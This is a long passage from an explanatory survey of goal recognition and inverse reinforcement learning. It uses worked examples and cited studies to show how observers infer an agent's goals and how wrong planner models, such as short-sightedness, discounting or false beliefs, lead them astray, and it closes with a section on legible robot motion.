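| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
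| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

If every walker is noisy-rational, the two moves cancel out and the observer is back to even odds. If there is any chance that the walker is short-sighted (m > 0), turning back makes A the more likely destination, though how much more likely depends on m. After the first step alone, the observer had to judge whether m was above or below 0.43 to tell which destination was more likely.

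Unlike the first step, the turn is also evidence about how the walker plans. A short-sighted walker makes a particular mistake on the way to A and then corrects it, whereas a noisy-rational walker can produce the same sequence only by making one mistake and one sensible choice.

Other explanations could weaken the conclusion. The walker may have forgotten their keys, which would not be evidence of their destination. Or they may have set out for B and changed their mind, in which case A is the current goal but wasn't the original one.

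### Trips with a known goal

The observer can also learn how the walker plans on a day when the observer knows the destination, perhaps because the walker is delivering a parcel to A. If the walker goes through R, the probability of short sight rises from 0.2 to 0.68, as in the earlier calculation.

Some days later, the same walker steps to R, and the observer doesn't know the destination. The probability of A is now 0.119 + 0.881 × 0.68, or 0.72. Without the parcel trip it would have been 0.30, so one earlier observation has reversed the conclusion.

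A second delivery to A through R would raise the probability of short sight to 0.95, and after the later step to R, the probability that the goal is A would also be 0.95. If the walker had instead taken the other road to A on the first delivery, the observer could have ruled out short sight, and the probability that the goal is B would have been 0.88 after the later step.

The calculation assumes that the walker plans the same way on both days. Someone carrying a parcel to an unfamiliar address might look at a map first. The observer also needs a way to know the first day's destination without interpreting the route.

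Experimenters can meet the second condition by assigning the goal. In Kasumba, Yu and colleagues' *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024), 200 people each played 15 games in which they had to reach a given square on a 6-by-6 grid with obstacles. The researchers trained a neural network on about 70,000 moves by 160 of the players. The network correctly predicted 84 per cent of moves by 20 other players, compared with 71 per cent for a model that always took a shortest path. Some of this difference may come from ties, because a grid often has several equally short paths and people may favour one of them.

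Kasumba and colleagues then used the network to redesign 30 new grids, so that the paths of people with different goals would diverge early. Another 200 people walked through either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. The grids designed with the learned model produced the least overlap between the opening moves of people with different goals. They also made it easier to infer a person's goal from the first part of the path.

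These results come from favourable conditions. The designers could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, and both groups of players came from the same online labour market and played the same kind of game. Still, the experiment shows that a model learned from known goals can carry over to new people and new layouts, which is an assumption of the walker calculation.

Learning from known goals can also replace the planning model. *GRAIL* (2026) uses imitation learning, which trains a program to copy demonstrations, and recognises goals by how well new behaviour matches what the program has learned. In a grid task with four goals and imperfect demonstrators, the version that copies actions directly recognised every goal from 30 per cent of the actions. Two earlier methods did better only when the demonstrations were perfect or there were very few goals. But imitation learning needs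 demonstrations of each goal, so it helps little with a goal the agent has never pursued.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

An observer may learn less from watching an agent choose between the same two roads on a thousand mornings than from watching it on one morning after a road closes. A new layout can also show how much more the agent values one thing than another. In a maze that Amin and Singh describe, a perfect planner always takes the shortest path to a square x, so the observer can't tell whether it also gets a smaller reward at another square, y. After the walls move, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, so the observer learns something about the relative size of the two rewards.

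Their guarantee that a few environments are enough relies on a search procedure. The observer first finds the best state by building environments in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. A single environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the list of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The gamble at which the agent switches gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

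With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven rounds of gambles. Few observers can build environments like these, in which a single action might carry the agent across the map, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add or remove walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

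A noisy-rational agent gives away more, because the observer sees how often it makes each choice as well as which choice it prefers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what this adds. Let π(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s, λ the noise level (equal to 1/β), and γ the discount factor, which is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Every reward function that fits the behaviour has the form

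r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

The function v gives the value of being in each state, and the observer can choose it freely. The earlier bonus for arriving at R, which cancels on leaving, is one such choice.

Suppose there are ten places and four possible moves from each. The reward function has 40 unknown numbers, but the behaviour supplies only 30 because the four probabilities at each place must sum to one. The remaining ten are the values v.

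If the observer also watches the agent in a second environment with the same rewards, the two versions of the formula must agree. This gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. The observer also recovers the scale, since it knows the noise level. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can still produce large errors in the reward.

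Sometimes no reward function fits both environments, which means that the assumed model of the agent is wrong or that the agent's goal has changed. A single environment can't provide this check, because whatever the agent's choice probabilities are there, some reward function fits them.

### Agents with different planning horizons

Cao and colleagues also show that two agents in the same environment can serve the same purpose as two environments, if the agents share a reward function but discount the future at different known rates. An agent that discounts the future heavily responds mostly to immediate rewards, so comparing it with a more patient agent helps the observer separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

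In practice the observer rarely knows the rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of doctors in intensive care who all want their patients to recover but differ in how soon they take them off a ventilator. The observer has to infer both what the doctors want and how far ahead each one looks.

Two such agents may not be enough. In Yao and colleagues' simplest test, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted the behaviour, each with its own reward function. About 40 per cent of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. With a third agent, only the true factors fitted, in this test and in two others.

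This happens because each new agent adds one unknown value per state but an equation for every action in every state. The result is encouraging for an observer who doesn't know the planner, since the agents' behaviour revealed both the reward function and part of the planner. But all the agents had to share a goal and differ only in their discounting, and the search used their exact choice probabilities. With estimated probabilities, the observer has to accept approximate matches, so more wrong answers fit.

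### Planners who change their minds

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. But people often behave as if the first delay matters most. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that behave this way, as well as agents that give full weight to rewards within a fixed number of steps and none to later ones.

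Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit afterwards 30, and going home 0. The person divides a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate call such a person naïve because they plan as if their future self will agree with them.

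Consider someone who gets a reward of 1 from buying the membership and −1 from exercising, with no later benefit from exercise. Buying is again worth 1, and exercising −1 when the time comes. Every choice has the same apparent value to both people, so they behave identically, even if both choose noisily. But if all rewards counted equally, the first person would be better off exercising and the second would be better off going home. Even an observer who knows exactly how they discount can't tell whether someone is failing to exercise when it would be better for them or just likes buying memberships.

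Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. In almost any environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps, even unlimited data can't distinguish between some reward functions that lead the observed agent to act identically but call for different behaviour under another way of discounting. The main exception is when both ways of discounting give the same relative weight to rewards now and one step later. Although the observer can predict the agent in that environment, they can't work out what a more patient planner with the same preferences would do, which a helper needs to know to correct the agent's impatience.

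The theorem applies to behaviour within a single environment, so a new choice may still distinguish the explanations. Suppose the gym offers free membership to anyone who makes a binding booking for tomorrow. The booking is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first person, who tends to accept, and −1/2 to the second, who tends to refuse. The offer distinguishes the explanations because the person decides before the exercise is close enough to dominate the decision.

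### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased agent can reveal more about its goal than a perfect planner can, if the observer knows the bias.

An observer can learn more about a driver's preferences when the driver plans badly. On a motorway, a driver who plans well merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A driver who looks only a short way ahead does the same if they don't care much about speed, but if they do care, they start to overtake on the wrong side because that brings more progress right away.

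To test how common this is, Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions, and considered 64 possible reward functions. They simulated agents with different biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism, the illusion of control and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment. An observer that knew the agent's exact bias watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, then used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward function. The score was the average log loss, which is low when the observer gives the true reward function a high probability.

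Given enough data, every bias except one led to better inferences than perfect planning at one or more strengths. The exception was a version of prospect theory, in which large gains and losses feel smaller than they are and losses weigh differently from gains. With 30 steps, strong optimism was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control at a setting where the agent treats all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely. Random noise came third. The results were similar in a more structured grid world.

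Noise helps here, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, because the frequency of an agent's mistakes shows how much it prefers one thing to another.

These comparisons use the best setting for each bias, and many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. A bias helps only when it makes agents with different goals behave differently. The agents were simulated, so the observer could know their biases exactly.

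The two-road example shows how much that knowledge matters. If the observer knows that the walker is short-sighted, the first step identifies the destination, so it provides one bit of information. If the observer knows that the walker is noisy-rational with β = 1, the step provides 0.47 bits. If the observer thinks short sight has a probability of 0.43, the step provides no information, because R is then equally likely for both destinations. The same step favors one destination if the walker is short-sighted and the other if the walker is noisy-rational, and at this probability the two effects cancel.

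### How long the choice took

The economics paper *Time Will Tell* (Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, 2021) shows that how long an agent hesitates can reveal a preference that can't be inferred from its choices alone. Observers usually record the choices and ignore the hesitation.

When the noise is skewed, the option an agent chooses most often may not be the one it values most on average. Suppose that the road through R seems one unit better than the other road to a walker on 60 per cent of mornings, and three units worse on the remaining 40 per cent. The walker usually takes the road through R, but on average values it 0.6 units less than the other road. The noisy-rational model rules this out by assuming a particular noise distribution, but the observer can't check that assumption from the choices.

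Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace that assumption with a different one, that people decide faster when the options seem further apart in value. They still assume that the noise averages to zero. They then prove that an agent prefers x to y on average if, for every time limit t,

P(chooses x within time t) ≥ P(chooses y within time t)

with a strict inequality for at least some time limits. A choice made within a given time means that the difference in value seemed at least a certain size. If the condition holds, differences of every size favour x at least as often as y, so the average difference must favour x too.

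The walker's choices between the two roads fail this test for R. The quickest decisions all favor the other road, because the walker chooses it on the mornings when the difference between the roads seems largest. The choices also fail the test for the other road, since R has the larger share once the observer includes the slow decisions. The observer therefore correctly draws no conclusion, whereas counting the choices would have led to the wrong one.

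The method fits an agent who weighs two options it already understands. If the agent is a limited-search planner, however, a quick decision may mean that the search was short. The short-sighted walker may take R immediately because they never considered what lies beyond it. Thinking time might then be better evidence of the search budget than of the goal, which would be consistent with Jacob and colleagues' finding that chess players have larger inferred budgets in games with more time per move. An observer who is unsure about the planner would need to model both effects.

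### What an observer can predict without knowing everything

Even after using all this evidence, the observer may be left with several explanations. The observer can still make a useful prediction if those explanations agree about what the agent will do next, or at least about what it won't do.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make this precise for an AI system in a new environment. They assume that the observer can see the outcomes the system is trying to maximise, that the system chooses what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions were accurate in the original environment. The observer doesn't know what the system believes about the causes behind those effects, so the observer can rule out a decision only if one particular alternative is better under every set of causal beliefs that fits the data.

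In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of patients have good blood pressure. The first treatment works for all of these patients and the second for half. All patients then start taking another drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

The patients whose blood pressure was already good give the first treatment an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond if their blood pressure were good. The system might believe that only the first treatment would work for them, or that only the second would. The first treatment's overall advantage could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

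More relevant experience would change this. If 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure from the outset and the treatments worked at the same rates, the first treatment's advantage would be between 0.35 and 0.55. The observer could then predict, without knowing the system's other beliefs, that it would choose the first treatment. At these rates, the observer can make this prediction whenever more than two-thirds of patients had good blood pressure from the outset.

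Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption of perfect choice. If the system reliably notices only advantages larger than some margin, the observer can rule out a decision only when the guaranteed advantage exceeds that margin. With a margin of 0.4, even the 90 per cent case would no longer be enough to rule one out. As with the cap on waste, the observer allows for imperfect planning by accepting fewer conclusions.

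Uncertainty about the goal also widens the range, because the system may be pursuing its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If the observer knows only that the two notions agree at least 90 per cent of the time when the measurement indicates health, the advantage in the original example could be anything from −0.64 to 0.82. If the two notions might be unrelated, it could be anywhere in the full range from −1 to 1. The same is true if the system learns that the environment has changed but the observer has no information about how. Evidence from several environments can narrow the range again.

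Some questions stay open however much behaviour the observer sees in the original environment. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the outcome for a person would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that a system's decisions and their results are always compatible with the system believing that its treatment is fair in this sense, and also with it believing that its treatment is very unfair. To find out which it believes, an observer needs evidence beyond its record of decisions.

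## What happens when the planner model is wrong

If an observer assumes that the walker is noisy-rational but the walker is short-sighted, the observer will infer the wrong destination from the step to R. The observer has to assume something about the planner, because behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish goals from planning errors, and any simple assumption about people will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow settings. When the observer's model doesn't match the real planner, it is misspecified, and the observer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one.

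### Temptation mistaken for preference

Random errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but systematic errors keep misleading the observer in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their preference wrong.

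In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. She probably didn't set out for doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. They explain her behavior with the same kind of discounting that makes people buy gym memberships they don't use. Suppose Alice divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d, and that a café meal is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut seems worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/6 = 1.67, and she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut seems worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, only 10/3 = 3.3.

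Suppose an observer thinks that Alice is noisy-rational with β = 1, and that she prefers one kind of food by four units, but doesn't know which. Each time she chooses a doughnut, the observer's odds that she prefers doughnuts go up by a factor of about 55. After two visits, the observer is more than 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and becomes surer with each further visit.

Evans and colleagues' program allows for this kind of discounting, and for agents who foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

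Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided, but they clearly weren't just counting visits. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the agent make two direct trips to the café and learned that it knew the area. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the next trip. Without this background, people more often suggested that the agent had a false belief or preferred one branch of the shop to the other.

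### False beliefs about how the world works

An agent with a false belief can plan well and still behave strangely. The AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes this person knew the opening hours has to find another reason for the trip, such as wanting a walk. Similarly, an observer who doesn't allow for forgetting might conclude that someone who keeps resetting their passwords enjoys doing it.

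In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine study false beliefs about what actions do. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so a player may steer a simulated spacecraft in a way that would work only if the craft moved more slowly. Reddy and colleagues first estimate these beliefs from tasks with known goals, by finding the rules of motion under which the player's actions would make most sense. They then use these rules to infer what the player wants in a new task.

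Learning a player's beliefs about what each action does requires several known tasks. With only one, the player's actions are consistent with believing that every action leads straight to the target. In a simulated grid, a method that learns the beliefs and the rewards together, without known tasks, did better than acting at random but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. They often crashed, and the estimated rules described a slower game than the real one. The program used these rules to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, then chose the thruster that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point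 scale.

This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped any player. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. What looks like a false belief would then be another form of limited planning.

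### How much a small error can matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate an observer's model of the agent has to be. They show that when an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can, in the worst case, lead the observer to infer a reward function far from the true one.

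The proof starts with the actions the observer saw and constructs an agent that follows the model almost exactly, but has an extra tendency to choose actions extremely close to those. In the example, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its reward function favours high numbers more as a parameter θ increases. The agent's θ is close to 0, but it has a bias that multiplies the weight it gives to numbers very near 1 by a billion. The observer sees the agent pick 1 and wrongly concludes that θ is close to 1.

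This bias barely changes the agent's overall behaviour, because the favoured range can be as narrow as the proof requires. If the favoured range covers a trillionth of the whole range, the agent picks a number from it about once in 1,700 choices. The observer is badly wrong only because they see that rare choice and no others. Hong and colleagues therefore think such cases are unlikely in practice.

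They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The model's error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the fit to an action to worsen at an increasing rate as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values, with c setting how quickly.

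The observer chooses the parameters that fit best under the model. With plenty of data, the true parameters can fit worse than these only to the extent that the model differs from the agent. If the fit worsens quickly away from the chosen parameters, the true ones must be nearby.

The guarantee limits the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires a model four times as accurate. The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the model's error when the observer misjudges how much the agent discounts the future. In a grid with five actions and a top reward of 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a limit of 500. By comparison, the divergence between always taking one action and choosing evenly among all five is only 1.6.

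Sensible behaviour can also violate the assumption. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best only when the reward at the goal is below 4 or above 6. An upward move fits two separate ranges of rewards, so a small error in the model could shift the observer's estimate from one range to the other.

They found no such jumps in their experiments. Simulated agents underestimated how often they would slip, discounted the future too heavily, misjudged their thrusters or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected *Lunar Lander* games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The observer's estimate of the landing site improved as they moved its model from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

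These tests were fairly easy because the observer had to infer only one number each time, such as the position of the landing pad. The intermediate models in the human test were also mixtures of near-perfect play and the imitation, so every change brought the model closer to the truth. A researcher who adds one realistic bias to a model and leaves out another can't be sure that the change will do the same.

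### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which wrong assumptions would still lead an observer with unlimited data to a correct answer.

Assuming the wrong noise level is a harmless mistake. If an agent has β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 1, the observer infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, but in the same proportions. In the two-road example, the known costs of the roads fix the scale, so a wrong β changes the observer's confidence in B after the step to R, but B is still the most likely goal.

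If the observer only needs to know what would be best for the agent, the noisy-rational model works for a much wider range of planners. Skalse and Abate prove that, for planners that take every action at least occasionally, the model is guaranteed to identify the best behaviour if and only if the planner takes the best action most often in every situation.

This result explains why systematic errors are so damaging. The careless walker makes many mistakes but still takes the better road more often than not. The short-sighted walker usually takes the worse road to A, and Alice usually buys the doughnut. A noisy-rational observer will treat these mistakes as the best actions because they are the most common ones.

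An observer who assumes perfect planning has no such tolerance for error. Even the noisy-rational model loses its guarantee if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a mistake about either one, however small, can cause a large error.

The cancelling bonuses from the discussion of ambiguity show how this happens. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98. A reward of 980 for arriving at R and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later then cancel exactly, because 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. The observer can't tell from the walker's behaviour whether the reward function includes them. But if the real discount factor is 0.99, the discounted penalty is 990, so passing through R brings a net loss of 10 units. A helper who planned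 with the correct factor and these inferred rewards would avoid R even when the road through it was several units shorter.

An observer would have to infer a strange reward function to make this mistake, and a prior that favours small or simple rewards could rule it out. The problem with the discount factor can also disappear if only one event has a reward, such as reaching a single destination, because it then doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Choosing from a list of destinations is therefore safer in this respect than inferring a full reward function.

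Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed choice probabilities can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 1, an agent who prefers A to B by 0.02 units picks A 50.5 per cent of the time, while one who prefers B by the same amount picks A 49.5 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point would be enough to mistake one agent for the other.

How serious this error is depends on the measure. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the reward parameters, which is tiny here. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small for opposite preferences and large for identical ones on different scales. Their measure ignores scale, so it treats these two agents as complete opposites. The confusion does the agent little harm if the observer knows that β is 1. Otherwise, the same near-even choices could come from a very careless agent with a strong preference,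 and the mistake could do serious harm.

### Learning the planner from data

Chan and colleagues found that a correctly known bias can make an agent's goals easier to infer, which is a reason to try learning the agent's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used a differentiable planner, a planning program that a learning algorithm can adjust gradually until its output matches the agent's behaviour. The method learns from demonstrations across similar tasks, so it relies on the agent planning similarly in all of them.

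The learned planner sometimes led to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the agent's bias. But a differentiable planner is less accurate than an exact one, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

*GRAIL* avoids this difficulty by imitating the agent's behaviour with a separate program for each goal, so it doesn't need a general model of how the agent plans.

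In the example that motivates it, someone can walk to a grocery store by going north and then east, or east and then north. The routes are equally long, but this person always goes north first, through a park. Their workplace is to the south-east. If they leave home heading east, they could be on a shortest route to either place, so a method that only compares route lengths can't tell which one they are going to. An observer who knows they always walk through the park to the store would infer that they are going to work.

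A simulated version with two goals gave the same result. After seeing 20 to 40 per cent of the route, all three versions of *GRAIL* recognised the goal every time. The baseline, which learns how to reach each goal by trial and error, had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, about the same as guessing. The F1 score counts both missed and mistaken identifications, and 1 is perfect.

The next table compares the baseline with the version that copies actions directly on a harder test with six goals. The agents either took the shortest route or made needless turns before every action.

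| Agent's behaviour | Share of route seen | Baseline F1 | Copying F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Needless turns | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Shortest routes | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Shortest routes | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Shortest routes | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Learning from demonstrations helped when the agent behaved oddly, but it was worse than assuming efficiency when the agent was efficient. The tests used only seven walks per goal for training and three for testing.

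The training and test walks followed the same rules, so the learned programs had the right model of the agent by design. They could be just as wrong as a hand-written model if the agent changed. After learning from someone who always goes through the park, *GRAIL* could mistake a more direct walker's trip to the grocery store for a trip to work. It also needs a closed list of goals and has not been tested in environments that work differently from the training one.

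### Test sets made with one planner

A recogniser can look more reliable than it is if its test problems all come from the same kind of planner. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the standard test sets come from planners with similar search methods, and that these sets don't test whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans.

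In one study, researchers generated five plans for each goal and used them to test a landmark-based goal recogniser, the kind that Gusmão and colleagues compared with language models. In one block-stacking problem with half of the actions visible, the program recognised the goal from only one of the five plans. If the test set had contained only that plan, the problem would have counted as solved.

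The program's precision is the share of the goals it selected that were correct. Across the full set, with a tenth of the actions visible, precision was 81 per cent under the loosest standard and 13 per cent when the program had to recognise a goal from all five plans. Some of this drop comes from the stricter standard itself, since a recogniser with an independent 70 per cent chance of success on each plan would succeed on all five only 17 per cent of the time. When every action was visible, precision stayed at 93 per cent or above, so the choice of plan matters most when the observer sees little of it.

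These five plans also all came from one planning program. Testing a recogniser on plans from people or short-sighted agents would show more about how well it works when its planner model is wrong.

### Signs of a wrong model

An observer can sometimes detect a wrong model without knowing the right one. One sign is that the observed actions are very improbable under every goal, as the walker's turn down the lane to the café was for a careful walker heading for either A or B. The observer has to check for this before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Any particular long walk is improbable, so the observer should compare the walk's probability with those of walks simulated from the model.

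Assuming more noise can hide this sign, as it did when the observer took that walker to be careless. An observer who must assume a lot of noise to explain the behaviour should therefore suspect the planner model as well as the list of goals.

The observer should also suspect its planner model if its conclusions keep reversing, as the cost-based scores did on the zigzag walk. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. A perfectly rational agent would do it immediately or never, but Alice does it on the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes rationality with random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the observer's estimate returns almost to where it started, and it attributes everything she did to noise. An observer who allows for the kind of discounting that leads to procrastination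 never becomes that confident.

Such reversals should be rare if the model and prior are right. Suppose an observer gives a goal a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that this ever falls to 50 per cent is then at most 2 per cent, because the probability of the other goals should stay at 1 per cent on average, and the average would be higher if that probability reached 50 per cent more than one time in 50. A single reversal may be bad luck or a real change of mind, but several in ten walks suggest that the model is wrong.

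An "error" that keeps recurring is another sign that the planner model may be wrong. Suppose the walker delivers ten parcels to A and goes through R on nine of the trips. A noisy-rational walker with β = 1 has about a 1 in 23 million chance of going through R at least nine times. Adding more noise wouldn't explain the pattern, since even a walker who chose the route by tossing a coin at the start of each trip would go through R that often only about 1 per cent of the time.

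The repetition shows that the errors aren't random, but not what causes them. The walker may be short-sighted, may believe that the road through R is shorter, or may like that road. Showing the walker a map could help distinguish these explanations, since someone with a false belief should change roads, while someone who likes the road probably won't.

A model can predict behaviour well and still get the goal wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about the person's habits could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, in this case the prediction for the last day.

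## Detours made on purpose, to inform or to mislead

The planner models so far treat a detour as the result of a slip, a bad plan or a false belief. They leave out the observer, but an agent may also take a longer route because someone is watching. A person reaching for one of two glasses may swing their hand wide of the other so that a companion can see early which one they want.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), a movement is predictable if someone who already knows the goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, your friends expect your diary to be in your usual scrawl, although neat writing would be easier to read.

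### The cheapest path and the clearest path

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficiency, so the most predictable path is the cheapest one:

predictability = e^(−cost of the path)

legibility = weighted average, over the journey, of P(true goal | path so far)

The weights fall steadily over the journey, so early clarity counts most. The observer scores each goal by multiplying its prior by e^(−wasted cost), which is the corrected cost-difference formula from the first section with β = 1.

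Suppose a bakery and a pharmacy are both ten steps away along a street that forks after four steps. An 11-step side lane also leads from the start to the bakery, but anyone going to the pharmacy would have to come back out of it. The table gives the probability that a walker is going to the bakery, assuming both shops were equally likely at first.

| Steps taken | By the street | By the lane |
|---|---|---|
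| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.9999 |

One extra step raises the legibility score from 0.65 to 0.94. It also makes the path less predictable, because someone who knew the walker wanted bread would think the lane only 0.37 times as likely as the street.

A detour helps an observer infer the goal only if the direct path is ambiguous and the detour leads away from the other possible goals. With three objects in a row, the clearest reach for the middle one is a straight line, because bending either way suggests a neighbour.

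Dragan and Srinivasa tested the contrast by showing people recruited online a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reaching for one of two objects. Viewers who had to name the target as soon as they knew it scored 6.75 on a measure of speed and accuracy for the legible reaches and 5.73 for the predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The effect was small, and the robot's direct reach didn't match people's expectations any better than its exaggerated one. An agent can't choose a clear detour without knowing what its observer considers normal, and five other people gave five different descriptions of how they thought the robot would move. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

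Exaggeration can also go too far. In some scenes, wider detours always rate higher under the formula, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited the path's cost and showed 297 people a dot moving under different limits. Scores peaked at a limit of 40, and raising it as far as 320 didn't improve them. In a follow-up, people who had seen half of the most exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was going to neither goal. The formula doesn't allow for that possibility because it includes only a fixed list of goals.

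### Legible plans from standard planners

Many tasks consist of separate actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. For these, Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, ask an existing planning program for up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. After each action in a plan, their program estimates how probable the true goal would look to an observer who uses a cost ratio like Vered and colleagues'. It then picks the plan with the highest value of

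average legibility − γ × cost

where γ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The next table shows results from six of their nine domains for an observer who sees every action in full. Each figure is a multiple of the cheapest plan's value.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Cost, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
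| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus activities | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid with obstacles and keys | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Server intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent can make its goal clear with little extra effort in the campus domain and with much more in block stacking, but it cannot do so in server intrusion. How clear the goal becomes also depends on what the observer can see. With no cost penalty, the gain in parcel logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15 when the observer missed 80 per cent of the actions and their details.

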